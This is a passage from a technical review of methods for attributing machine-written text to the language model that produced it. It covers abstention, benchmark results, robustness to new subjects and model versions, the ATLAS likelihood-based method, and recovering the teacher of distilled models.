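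These figures make the method look better than it is. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the best version also had to reject 37% of the familiar ones when there were ten classes, and 70% when there were a hundred. The odds formula added very little. In a comparison on a larger network, it scored 0.939 and 0.805, while a plain threshold on the highest confidence scored 0.938 and 0.799. The formula also tends to overstate "none", so most builders could probably skip it and use the plain threshold.

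Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, had already used such thresholds to sort documents by topic. Their network has one yes-or-no output per topic and rejects a document if every confidence is below that topic's own threshold. To set the thresholds, they treat the confidences of a topic's training documents as one half of a bell curve centred on 1 and estimate its standard deviation, *σᵢ*. The threshold is

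*tᵢ* = max(0.5, 1 − 3*σᵢ*).

If the confidences typically fall 0.05 short of 1, the threshold is 0.85. Shu and colleagues trained the network on some of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested it on all of them. The scores are macro-F1, with "none" counted as one more class. OpenMax is an earlier method that adds a rejection option to a softmax network.

| Topics in training | OpenMax | One-vs-rest, all thresholds 0.5 | One-vs-rest, fitted thresholds |
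|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.76 | **0.82** |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | **0.85** |
| 15 | 0.76 | **0.87** | 0.86 |

The fitted thresholds helped most when three-quarters of the topics were new. In that setting, on reviews of 50 kinds of product, they scored 0.61, compared with 0.51 for fixed thresholds and 0.42 for OpenMax. A weakness is that they are fitted on training documents. If the network's confidences on those documents fall only 0.01 short of 1, the threshold becomes 0.97 and the system may reject many genuine texts. Fitting on held-out texts would be safer, as in calibration.

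A detector can also be trained on examples that belong to none of its classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested this with a classifier of apple leaf diseases, using photographs of flowers, cars and textures as unfamiliar images. On flowers, softmax had an AUROC of 0.415, meaning it was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Five independent yes-or-no outputs raised this to 0.794, but at a setting that accepted 95% of leaves, they still accepted about 75% of flowers. Shah then added a sixth class for "none" and trained it on 1,600 miscellaneous photographs. AUROC rose to at least 0.999 on all three unfamiliar collections, although none of them was in the training data.

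Text attribution probably can't match that, because an essay by an unknown chatbot resembles essays by the known ones, while nearly any photograph differs from a close-up of a leaf. A builder can train a "none" class on texts by Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but a future model may write more like GPT than like any of those three.

### Abstention with a guarantee

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested abstention on attribution itself, using passages about financial risk from seven language models and a human class. The method, conformal prediction, starts with the confidence the classifier gives to the true source of each held-out text. Suppose 95% of those confidences are at least 0.30. For a new text, the system then lists every source with a confidence of at least 0.30. It names a source if the list has exactly one entry and abstains if the list is empty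 or has several. As long as new texts are drawn the same way as the held-out ones, the list will include the true source at least about 95% of the time.

Armstrong then had language models rewrite the machine-written passages in four ways. The percentages are shares of all texts, averaged over the seven source models.

| Texts | System named one source | That source was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0.4% |
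| Translated and translated back | 72.7% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrased | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten to hide the source | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 54.7% | 40.8% |

The system abstained on almost all paraphrased texts, which made it nearly useless on them but not dangerous. The change of style was much worse, because the system still named a source for more than half of the texts, and about three in four of those names were wrong. For one of the seven models, it named a wrong source for 85.7% of the texts. The 95% guarantee doesn't cover rewritten texts, and nothing in the system's output would show a user that a text had been rewritten.

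In a separate test, Armstrong left one of the seven models out of training and measured how well a detector recognised that model's texts as unfamiliar. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on which model was left out.

### Requiring three classifiers to agree

A system can also abstain when its classifiers disagree. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers with different architectures and training texts to attribute English text to the Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI family of models. The researchers all work for Copyleaks, which sells AI-text detectors, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They tested the classifiers on 50,000 texts from each family, first with a majority vote and then with a rule that names a family only if all three choose it.

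| | Wrong names | No answer | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1,294 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Majority vote | 1,080 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Unanimous vote | 234 | 2,113 | 0.0004 |

The false-positive rate is the average over the four families. Requiring a unanimous vote left 1.06% of the 200,000 texts unanswered. A majority vote got 846 of those wrong and the other 1,267 right, so the stricter rule lost about three correct answers for every two errors it avoided. That is a good trade if a false attribution could lead to a lawsuit, the kind of harm Bitton and colleagues have in mind.

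They report an average precision of 0.9988, computed without the unanswered texts. Excluding those texts doesn't affect precision, which is calculated only from texts the detector answered, but it raises recall to 99.9%, compared with 98.8% if each unanswered text counts as a miss.

The benefit of voting depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on less than one text in 200,000, given their error rates of 1.5%, 0.6% and 2.4%. But all three chose the same wrong family 234 times. Some texts evidently mislead all three, and adding more classifiers of a similar kind probably wouldn't help much with those.

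The system also has no human class. Given an essay by a person, it can only name a model family or abstain, and Bitton and colleagues don't report how often it would do each. Anyone using it would first need a separate detector to check that a machine wrote the text.

The classifiers were also tested on texts by four models from outside the training data, each of which had answered the same 13,000 prompts. They disagreed on all of the texts by xAI's Grok-1, 99.3% of those by Microsoft's phi-4 and 65% of those by Mistral's Mixtral. They unanimously attributed 26% of the Mixtral texts to OpenAI and 8.8% to Llama. But they also unanimously attributed 74.2% of the texts by DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI.

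The first two results are suspiciously good. Three classifiers picking among four families at random would all agree on one text in 16, or about 6%, so agreement on less than 1% means they disagreed systematically. Perhaps each classifier assigns unfamiliar text to its own default family, and the three defaults happen to differ. If so, retraining the classifiers could change the result a great deal. Grok-1 was also an easy case, because xAI released it as a base model, without assistant training. Sun and colleagues could tell a Qwen base model from its own assistant version 96.8% of the time.

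Bitton and colleagues take the DeepSeek result as a sign of strong stylistic similarity to OpenAI's models and leave its cause open. A classifier trained on both can still distinguish them. Sun and colleagues trained one on texts by ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, and it told them apart 97.2% of the time. That was the lowest figure for any pair among their five chatbots, which is consistent with the two being similar. A classifier trained without DeepSeek texts isn't trained to detect the remaining differences, so three such classifiers can easily make the same mistake.

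Something similar happens with image generators. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 17 generators and tested on ten others, with a threshold that accepted 95% of images from the known generators. Fine-tuned versions of a known generator were the hardest to reject. The classifier also attributed most images from Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 to known generators with high confidence. The known generators included Midjourney 7.

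## How accurate is attribution among known sources?

When every text comes from a source in the training data, attribution can be almost perfect. The best networks that Ko and colleagues tested correctly attributed about 99.5% of texts from five model families, and a majority vote of the three Copyleaks classifiers did as well with four families. In other tests of this kind, similar networks were right for only about 60% of texts. Differences in how researchers trained the detectors and what they asked the models to write explain some of the gap.

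### The Counter Turing Test

In the Counter Turing Test, a contest at a 2025 workshop, every team worked with the same texts. To make them, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025, *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*) had six models write from the same abstracts of New York Times articles: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 72B and Yi-Large. With the original articles, this came to 73,193 texts, about 10,450 from each source. Because the models shared the abstracts, a detector couldn't recognise one of them by its subjects.

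Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*, report that macro-F1 for naming the model ranged from 0.19 to 0.95. Five of the eleven teams scored at least 0.99 for telling human from machine text.

| Place | Main method | Naming the model | Human or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeBERTa networks trained on text with added junk words | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Decision trees using word counts and style measures | 0.92 | 1.00 |
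| 3 | BART, another pretrained network | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Decision trees using content measures and rewriting tests | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Decision trees using embeddings and 11 style measures | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 7 | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10 | BERT trained to give written reasons | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The other four teams scored between 0.57 (sixth place) and 0.19 (last place). Random guessing among six models would score about 0.17. The labels for this task also included "human". If the scores include that class and the winners made no mistakes on it, their average F1 for the six models alone was 0.945.

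The runners-up used a set of decision trees instead of a neural network, with each tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They gave the trees counts of single words and word pairs, plus measures of style, complexity, bias and emotion. They scored 0.92, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that word choice provides most of the information that identifies the model.

The winning system, described by Trivedi and Sivanesan (2025) in *Sarang at DEFACTIFY 4.0*, is harder to explain. They first fine-tuned a small DeBERTa network on the unaltered contest texts. It was nearly perfect at telling human from machine text but scored only 0.29 at naming the model. They then inserted random strings of three to eight letters into the training texts, one for every ten words, and trained the same network again, which raised its score to 0.945. A weighted average of this network and a second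 one, trained first on clean text and then on text with random strings, scored slightly higher and won the contest.

Trivedi and Sivanesan blame the low first score on overfitting. They say the network had memorised its training texts and the junk words made memorising harder. That is probably part of the explanation, but it's odd that a network with 7,321 training texts per source did so much worse than decision trees on the same dataset. The test texts may also have differed from the training texts in some way that the network learned to ignore when trained with junk words, though Roy and colleagues mention no such difference. A larger DeBERTa reached only 0.66 with the same junk words, so the winning result seems to have depended on a lucky combination of network and training.

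Training length can matter as much. In *MGTBench*, an early benchmark with six models and a human class, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on short stories. Its F1 was 0.44 after one pass through the training data, 0.76 after five and 0.84 after twenty. A score of 0.47 in the contest may therefore reflect a poorly trained detector. The top scores are better evidence of how much the six models' texts differ, while the lower ones suggest what a builder might get on a first attempt.

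The perfect scores for telling human from machine text also need a caveat, because the detector may have relied on leftover web page text. Two sample texts that Trivedi and Sivanesan print end with the words "Slideshow controls", which look like they came from the newspaper's website. A model writing from an abstract would be unlikely to add them. If many of the human articles have such leftovers, a detector could recognise those articles without learning anything about human writing, though the leftovers wouldn't help it tell the six models apart.

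The organisers' baseline has each candidate model rewrite the text, then names the model that changed it least, on the assumption that a model makes few changes to its own prose. It scored 0.05, about what a detector would get by naming the same model every time. This may be because some models edit all text more lightly than others, in which case amounts of editing, like uncalibrated confidences, can't be compared between models.

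### Whole articles

The highest scores come from tests in which models write long texts from scratch. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) covers seven open-weight models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral, which wrote articles from the headlines of 41,426 HuffPost articles. The original articles served as an eighth source. The machine-written articles often exceeded 1,000 tokens, and the training set had about 33,000 articles per source. The paper's detector, which uses contrastive training and picks the source with the nearest centroid, reached an F1 of 0.997. Four other fine-tuned networks scored at least 0.986.

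They then varied the test texts without retraining the detector.

| Test texts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Articles written as in training | 0.997 |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 0.995 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.983 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.838 |
| Articles that each model rewrote itself | 0.871 |
| Human articles that a model revised | 0.286 |
| Human articles that a model continued | 0.148 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Raising it to 1.0 lowered the detector's score by 16 points, with the same models and headlines. This matters in practice because an investigator seldom knows the temperature used to generate a text.

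The last two rows are close to 0.125, the score expected from guessing among eight sources. The detector was trained only on articles with a single author, so these results don't prove that models leave no trace in text they revise. The scoring is also strict, because it counts a revised article as the model's work even if nearly all the words are the journalist's. A detector that labels such an article "human" is marked wrong.

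Averages of token statistics did badly even on the unaltered articles, where the best F1 was 0.343. He and colleagues had found a similar result on essays two years earlier, with an F1 of at most 0.39 from token statistics and 0.927 from a fine-tuned BERT. Log-likelihood had an F1 of 0.970 at separating human essays from those of one model, ChatGLM, but only 0.374 at attribution. He and colleagues plotted the scores and found that the models' values were mostly higher than the human ones but overlapped heavily with one another.

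La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, ran a similar test in 18 languages. Seven models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, wrote news articles from real headlines. The training set had about 1,000 texts per source in each language. The best detectors, two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model with four billion parameters, each reached a macro-F1 of 0.93. A detector that combined nine token statistics reached 0.45.

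With a multilingual encoder, the contrastive detector from OpenTuringBench averaged 0.90 across the languages but only 0.78 in English. It had scored 0.997 on OpenTuringBench, which is all in English. This time the encoder and most of the models were different, there was far less English training text, and the articles were shorter (Greco and colleagues describe them as short news articles). Of these differences, length may matter least, because Sun and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. He and colleagues found that most detectors were near their best at 200 words on the simpler task of telling human from machine text.

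English was one of the harder languages even for the best detector, which scored 0.91 on English, 0.97 on Slovak and 0.85 on Chinese. La Cava and colleagues suggest that models write English so fluently that their styles converge. If so, detectors may recognize models in Slovak partly by the mistakes the models make, and attribution in smaller languages could get harder as models improve.

Detectors also need training text in the right language. The best one trained only on English averaged 0.43 over all 18 languages, while the best one trained only on Russian averaged 0.68. La Cava and colleagues think a detector learns deeper patterns from Russian than from English because Russian has many word endings. Detectors trained on other Slavic languages transferred about as well, which supports this explanation. However, eight of the 18 languages are Slavic, which raises the averages of detectors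 trained on Slavic languages.

Related models were easier to confuse. One of the seven was Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama, and both were hard to attribute when a detector trained on English had to classify text in other languages. But this similarity only causes errors if related models have separate labels. On OpenTuringBench, a detector trained on text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correctly labeled articles by a 70-billion-parameter Llama as "Llama".

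### Polished abstracts

Many people ask a chatbot to improve a text they have already written. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) tested attribution on this kind of text in *Beyond Via*. They had models from four families rewrite 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They used one prompt that requested a revision and a longer one that told the model to act as a professional academic editor. They trained their classifiers on the rewritten abstracts, whereas the detector in OpenTuringBench had not been trained on edited text.

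The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier with the longer prompt. The older versions are GPT-3.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The newer ones, all from the second half of 2025, are GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Candidates | Older versions | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT or DeepSeek | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT or Gemini | 90.1% | 90.4% |
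| GPT or Claude | 95.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek or Gemini | 76.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek or Claude | 93.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemini or Claude | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| All four | 78.6% | 63.0% |

These figures are slightly inflated because Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the one that did best on the test set. Across three classifiers and both prompts, accuracy in telling all four models apart averaged 74% for the older versions and 62% for the newer ones.

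The drop in accuracy from two candidates to four is about what we would expect if pairwise comparisons were independent. To identify the source among four models, a classifier has to rank it above each of the other three. Accuracy averages 83.5% across the six pairs of newer models, so three independent comparisons would all be correct 0.835³, or 58%, of the time. The actual figure was 63%. The same calculation explains why having eight candidates did not hurt accuracy on OpenTuringBench. If a classifier can separate each pair 99.9% of the time, all seven comparisons will be correct more than 99% of the time.

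The pairs of models that were hard to tell apart changed from one generation to the next. DeepSeek and Claude were one of the easiest pairs to distinguish in the older versions and one of the hardest in the newer ones, so a list of similar models goes out of date quickly.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy for newer versions may mean that models are becoming more alike. They also found that the newer models' rewrites shared more wording with the original abstracts. This could also explain the lower accuracy, because a model that changes fewer words leaves less evidence of its identity, whatever its style.

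Sun and colleagues' classifiers were 97.1% accurate among five chatbots. Geng and colleagues used the same code and settings, so their lower accuracy must come from the texts, which were polished, short and fewer in number (at most 2,000 training texts per model, compared with 10,000 in Sun and colleagues' study). Polishing is probably the main reason, since most of a polished abstract's content and many of its words come from the human author.

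In a further test, Geng and colleagues added the original abstracts as a human class and treated three GPT versions as separate sources, making seven classes in all. The best classifier, which used a large language model converted into an encoder, was right 72.6% of the time. The other three were right 56% to 61% of the time. Each classifier attributed between 16% and 31% of the human abstracts to a model. Human texts were among the easiest to recognise in tests with whole articles, but the machine texts here began as human abstracts, which makes the two much harder to tell apart.

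The best classifier also had an F1 of at least 0.80 for each GPT version, but only 0.71 for Gemini, 0.55 for Claude and 0.49 for DeepSeek. The GPT versions may have been easier to identify because each GPT class contained texts from a single model, and the three models were released over almost three years. The other classes each mixed several versions in the same number of texts, so the classifier had to learn more styles from fewer examples of each.

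### A 97% based on 120 texts

Najjar and colleagues studied ChatGPT, Llama, Claude, Perplexity and Google's Bard. They removed punctuation and very common words, converted the remaining words to TF-IDF weights and trained three classifiers. The 97% accuracy came from a random forest, while boosted decision trees reached 94% and a recurrent neural network 88%. As in the 2020 comparison by Uchendu and colleagues, the random forest did best on a small dataset.

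The network recognised one-eighth of Claude's texts and five-eighths (62.5%) of Llama's, which suggests that each had eight test texts. The make-up of the test set supports this. Najjar and colleagues used 120 texts, 68 human and 52 machine, to compare their detector with GPTZero, a commercial one. The machine texts averaged about ten for each of the five chatbots, so a random draw could easily leave only eight for two of them.

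The 97% accuracy amounts to about four errors in 120 texts. All three classifiers recognised every human text, so all the errors were on chatbot texts. If the attribution test had the same mix of texts, the random forest correctly attributed about 48 of 52 chatbot texts, or 92%. Its average recall over the six sources, 94%, implies nearly the same figure. With so few texts, the true rate for chatbot texts could plausibly be between 82% and 97%.

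The test gives almost no information about accuracy on any single chatbot, because a detector that recognises only 69% of Claude's texts would still get eight out of eight right about one time in twenty.

The human essays may also have been easy to recognise simply because they were longer. Going by Najjar and colleagues' word counts, the human essays had about 300 words each after common words were removed, and the chatbots' texts had about 50. All the writers answered the same two assignments, one on car-free cities and one on the American electoral college, but a text six times as long contains many more different words.

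To see which words the random forest relied on, Najjar and colleagues used LIME, a tool that repeatedly makes small changes to a text and records how the classifier's output changes. The most important words for the human class were plain ones such as "thing", "get", "go" and "many". For ChatGPT they included "embrace" and "trust", and for Claude "thank", "please" and "sincerely". Some of these could be habits of the chatbots. Others clearly come from the assignments, such as "transportation" for Bard, "election" for Llama and "Senator" for Perplexity, since some of the texts were letters to a senator. Such words would help little with essays on other topics, and Najjar and colleagues do not claim that their classifiers work on them.

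## Does attribution survive new subjects and new model versions?

A detector's training texts rarely cover every subject, and they go out of date whenever a developer releases a new model. Domain shift is a change of subject or genre between training and test texts, and version shift is a change to other versions of the same model families. Ko and colleagues built MAABench, a benchmark that measures the two separately and together.

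It covers five families with four versions of each. Detectors train only on the oldest version.

| Family | Training version | Test versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.6 |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3, 3.5, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 2501 | Small 3.1, 3.2, 2603 |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B, 4 Scout |

The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia entries, scientific abstracts and product reviews, about 30,000 per family. Patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests with new subjects. All the models were given the same headlines, titles or product details, and had to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings, lists or introductory remarks. These limits remove the openings and formatting that make chatbots' replies easy to tell apart. There is no human class, so random guessing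 would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Familiar conditions | New subjects | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using token statistics | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Four earlier neural networks | 99.5–99.6% | 94.7–95.3% | 70.2–72.0% | 63.3–65.3% |
| ATLAS | **99.7%** | **98.0%** | **84.3%** | **74.3%** |

Ko and colleagues propose a method called ATLAS. They ran the four earlier networks on a seven-billion-parameter encoder, the same size as the model inside ATLAS, so ATLAS's lead doesn't come from a bigger network.

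For the earlier networks, new subjects raised the error rate from about 0.5% to 5%, and new model versions raised it to nearly 30%. The change of subject may account for only part of the rise to 5%, because the models were also given new instructions to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum.

Changing both the subject and the model version hurts accuracy more than the separate results suggest. If the two effects were independent, ATLAS would still be right about 83% of the time, but its accuracy was only 74.3%.

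The test is harsher than real use in one way, because MAABench allows training on only one version per family, while a company that maintains a detector can train it on every version released so far. Ko and colleagues don't measure how much the extra versions would help.

### How ATLAS works

ATLAS is a version of the likelihood test described earlier, with a trained stand-in for each family in place of the candidate models.

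All the stand-ins share one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights stay frozen. Each family *k* gets a light adaptation of it by a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two small matrices to some of the model's weight matrices:

*Wₖ* = *W* + *BₖA*.

The families share *A*, but each has its own *Bₖ* and its own learned vector, which goes in front of the text and indicates which family to imitate. Training adjusts only these additions, which amount to 0.33% of the model's parameters.

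For a training text of *n* tokens from family *k*, training minimises

−(1/*n*) Σₜ *ℓₖₜ*,

where *ℓₖₜ* is the log-probability that adaptation *k* gives to token *t*, given the tokens before it. The Claude adaptation therefore learns to predict the next token in Claude's texts. The label only determines which adaptation a text trains. Nothing in this objective rewards the Claude adaptation for giving a low probability to GPT's texts.

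To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through the model once per family and compares the results token by token. Family *k*'s score on token *t* is

*rₖₜ*(*T*) = exp(−(1/*T*) Σⱼ max(*ℓⱼₜ* − *ℓₖₜ*, 0)),

where *j* runs over the other families. The family that finds the token most probable scores 1, and the rest score between 0 and 1. *T* is a setting that softens the differences when it is large. ATLAS averages over all tokens and over four values of *T* (1, 2, 4 and 8),

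*Rₖ* = (1/4*n*) Σ_T Σₜ *rₖₜ*(*T*),

and names the family with the highest *Rₖ*.

Suppose there are only three families, and they give a token probabilities of 0.60 (Claude), 0.30 (GPT) and 0.15 (Gemini). With *T* = 1, Claude scores 1 because its probability is the highest. GPT scores 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, because only Claude's probability is higher. Gemini's probability is lower than both, so it scores 0.15/0.30 × 0.15/0.60, or 0.125. With *T* = 8, the scores for Claude, GPT and Gemini are 1, 0.92 and 0.77.

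Ko and colleagues call this maximum with zero "clipping". A family gets no extra points for beating the others by a wide margin, so a single token can change the comparison between two families by at most one point. Suppose GPT's adaptation gives 150 tokens of a text a probability 5% higher than Claude's does, Claude's gives one unusual surname a probability 10,000 times higher, and the two are equal on all other tokens. If we add up log-probabilities, GPT leads by 7.3 on the 150 tokens but Claude leads by 9.2 on the surname, so Claude wins because of one word. With clipping and *T* = 1, GPT gains about 7.1 points on the 150 tokens and loses only 1 on the surname.

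### Modelling a source or separating it from the rest

If comma frequency were enough to separate the training texts, a one-vs-rest detector for Claude could rely on it alone, and would then fail if the next version of Claude used fewer commas. ATLAS's adaptation for Claude has to predict every token, so it must also learn the verbs and sentence patterns Claude uses most. It learns no boundary between Claude and the other sources, because ATLAS compares sources only when it scores a new text.

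Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) make this argument for classification in general in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They argue that once an ordinary classifier can use a shortcut to label most of its training examples correctly, the remaining errors do little to make it learn anything else. On tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, a classifier that modelled whole images was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a standard one.

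The evidence from their only text dataset, a collection of online comments, is weaker. Modelling the whole text gave 61.4% accuracy on the hardest group of comments, compared with 58.1% for the best alternative. But on comments like those in training, its accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for a standard classifier. ATLAS did not lose accuracy in this way on MAABench, so Ko and colleagues' results are the better argument for using this approach in attribution.

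Adding a source might also be easier with this design than with one-vs-rest. The adaptations in ATLAS have no negative examples to update, so a builder could perhaps freeze *A* and train one new *Bₖ*. But Ko and colleagues leave adding families without full retraining to future work.

### Which parts of ATLAS matter

Ko and colleagues removed parts of ATLAS and retrained it on 10,000 texts per family. The first row below shows the best earlier network, trained on the same amount of data.

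| | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Likelihood training, with *B* shared by all families | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| Separate *Bₖ* for each family | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| Separate *Bₖ* and clipping | **82.8%** | **72.1%** |

Switching to likelihood training accounted for about half of the gain on new model versions. When the subject changed as well, clipping contributed more than everything else combined. The three variants of ATLAS were within 0.7 points of one another on familiar texts and on texts where only the subject was new.

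With half a billion parameters, ATLAS still reached 78.3% on new model versions, better than any of the earlier networks, which were fourteen times as large. On new subjects it reached 88.2%, worse than all of those networks when they had the full training set.

Training on more text from older versions, such as GPT-5, helped surprisingly little in identifying text by newer ones, such as GPT-5.6. ATLAS was right on 80.1% of texts by new versions when trained on 1,000 texts per family, and on 84.4% when trained on the full 30,000.

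### New subjects and new tasks

Accuracy can fall much more on new subjects than it does on MAABench. In OpenTuringBench, La Cava and Tagarelli's benchmark, the training texts are all news articles and the new texts are essays. When Ko and colleagues tested the four earlier networks on it, the networks' accuracy fell from 90–99.9% on news to 41–62% on essays (guessing among the seven models gets 14%). ATLAS identified the right model for 95.7% of the essays, so the essays contain enough evidence to do so. The other networks had apparently learned how each model writes news. Training on four kinds of text, as in MAABench, probably makes this less likely.

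Academic writing falls in between. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had five models polish human texts from the sciences, the humanities and the social sciences. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier to attribute each text to one of the five models or a human. Its F1 was between 0.82 and 0.88 when training and test texts came from the same field, and between 0.67 and 0.83 when they came from different ones. Moving between the sciences and the social sciences hardly changed F1, while moving between the sciences and the humanities lowered it most. Adding a few labelled texts from the new field improved attribution by only 3.7% on average, compared with 13.2% for telling human from machine text.

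The task given to the model can matter more than the subject. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eight models, one per family, to four sets of prompts. One set contained five kinds of task, with 40 prompts each. They trained a simple classifier on the answers to three sets and tested it on the answers to the fourth. Its accuracy averaged 75.5% over the four sets, about six points lower than when its training data included all four.

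| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining several given sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.9% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the last two tasks, the prompt supplies most of the content, so the model determines less of the text. Part of the drop probably comes from a lack of training on such texts, since Geng and colleagues' classifiers did better on polished abstracts after training on them. It is therefore much harder to identify a chatbot from a draft it tidied up than from advice it wrote, even on the same subject.

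### Why new versions do more damage

When only the subject changes, the text still comes from the same model, with habits from the same training. Sun and colleagues' experiments with swapped training answers suggest that many of those habits come from fine-tuning, and a developer can change the fine-tuning data with every release. A new version in the same family may therefore lose some of the habits a detector used to recognise the family.

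Size seems to matter less than generation. Switching to larger versions of Llama and Qwen hardly affected accuracy on OpenTuringBench, and the same was true of ATLAS. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of Llama models apart, where guessing gets 50%. The classifiers were right 61% of the time for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and 72% for the 70-billion-parameter version and Llama 4 Maverick. On MAABench, accuracy also fell as versions got further from the one used in training. By the newest GPT version, ATLAS had lost its clear lead over La Cava and Tagarelli's detector, and the two were within 1.5 points of each other.

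ATLAS's errors skew towards Claude. With new versions, it attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude. When the subject was new too, the shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%, so it attributed more of Gemini's texts to Claude than to Gemini. It still recognised over 92% of Claude's own texts. But the test has equally many texts from each family, so when both subject and version were new, those errors alone mean that at most 57% of the texts it attributed to Claude were Claude's.

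Opus 4.6 was the newest of the five training models. Later versions of Gemini and GPT may resemble it because they come from the same period, but Ko and colleagues don't test that explanation.

Text from new model versions is still easy to distinguish from human text, but model families become harder to tell apart. Detectors that Ko and colleagues trained on MAABench to tell human from machine text had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new versions, and at least 0.968 when the subject changed as well.

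Detectors that rely on token statistics can fail on new model versions even at the easier task of telling human from machine text. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such human-or-machine detectors on 29 versions from seven model families. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the detectors, had an AUROC of 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku but 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, it did slightly better on Qwen 2 and 2.5 than on Qwen 1.5.

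Yu and colleagues advise training detectors on at least the first version of every model family. For a detector that learns from examples, this raised AUROC by about five points on later versions of GPT-4, but by less than two on later versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The advice is sensible but insufficient, because the detectors in MAABench train on an earlier version of every family and still lose a great deal of accuracy on later ones.

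Retraining can help, and it works best if the builder has kept the old training texts. Liu and colleagues added a sixth source to a five-source RoBERTa detector by training it further on the new model's texts, with fewer than 100 examples of the old sources. Its average F1 was 0.60, because the further training erased much of what the network had learned about the old sources. Techniques designed to prevent this loss raised the F1 to 0.66, while training on all six sources at once gave 0.84.

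### Family resemblance in older models

Models that share a name don't necessarily share a style. Thorat and Yang (2024), in *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?*, trained 92 human-or-machine classifiers, nearly all of them on human texts plus the output of a single model, and tested which other models each classifier could detect. A classifier that detects two model families has probably learned stylistic features that both share, although this test does not measure attribution.

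Classifiers usually worked well on other models from the same family, and some also worked well on a different family. On opinion posts from Reddit, classifiers trained on Llama had an average AUROC of 0.97 on texts by GLM, a Chinese model, and the classifier trained on GLM did equally well on Llama. Classifiers trained on the other five families scored between 0.38 and 0.60 on Llama, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Classifiers trained on Meta's OPT models detected texts from the BigScience models, T0 and BLOOM, better (0.93) than classifiers trained on BigScience's own models did (0.83).

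Transfer between models could also work in only one direction. On rewritten student essays, a classifier trained on GPT-4o detected Llama 2 with an AUROC of at least 0.977, but classifiers trained on Llama 2 scored at most 0.59 on GPT-4o. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 scored 0.975 on GPT-4o, so a GPT label would still have been informative across those two versions.

### Recovering the teacher of a distilled model

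Ko and colleagues also used ATLAS to look for a teacher model's style in models distilled from it. They trained ATLAS only on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and collected nearly 2,000 texts from each of six distilled models whose teachers are publicly known.

They changed the scoring for this test. For each family, they took the text's average log-probability under that family's adaptation and subtracted its average under the frozen model. They then standardised the result against texts by Mistral and Llama, to correct for families that score high on every text. If no adaptation fit the text better than the frozen model did, they counted the text as rejected.

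| Student's base model | Teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Gemini | 76.0% | 0.6% |
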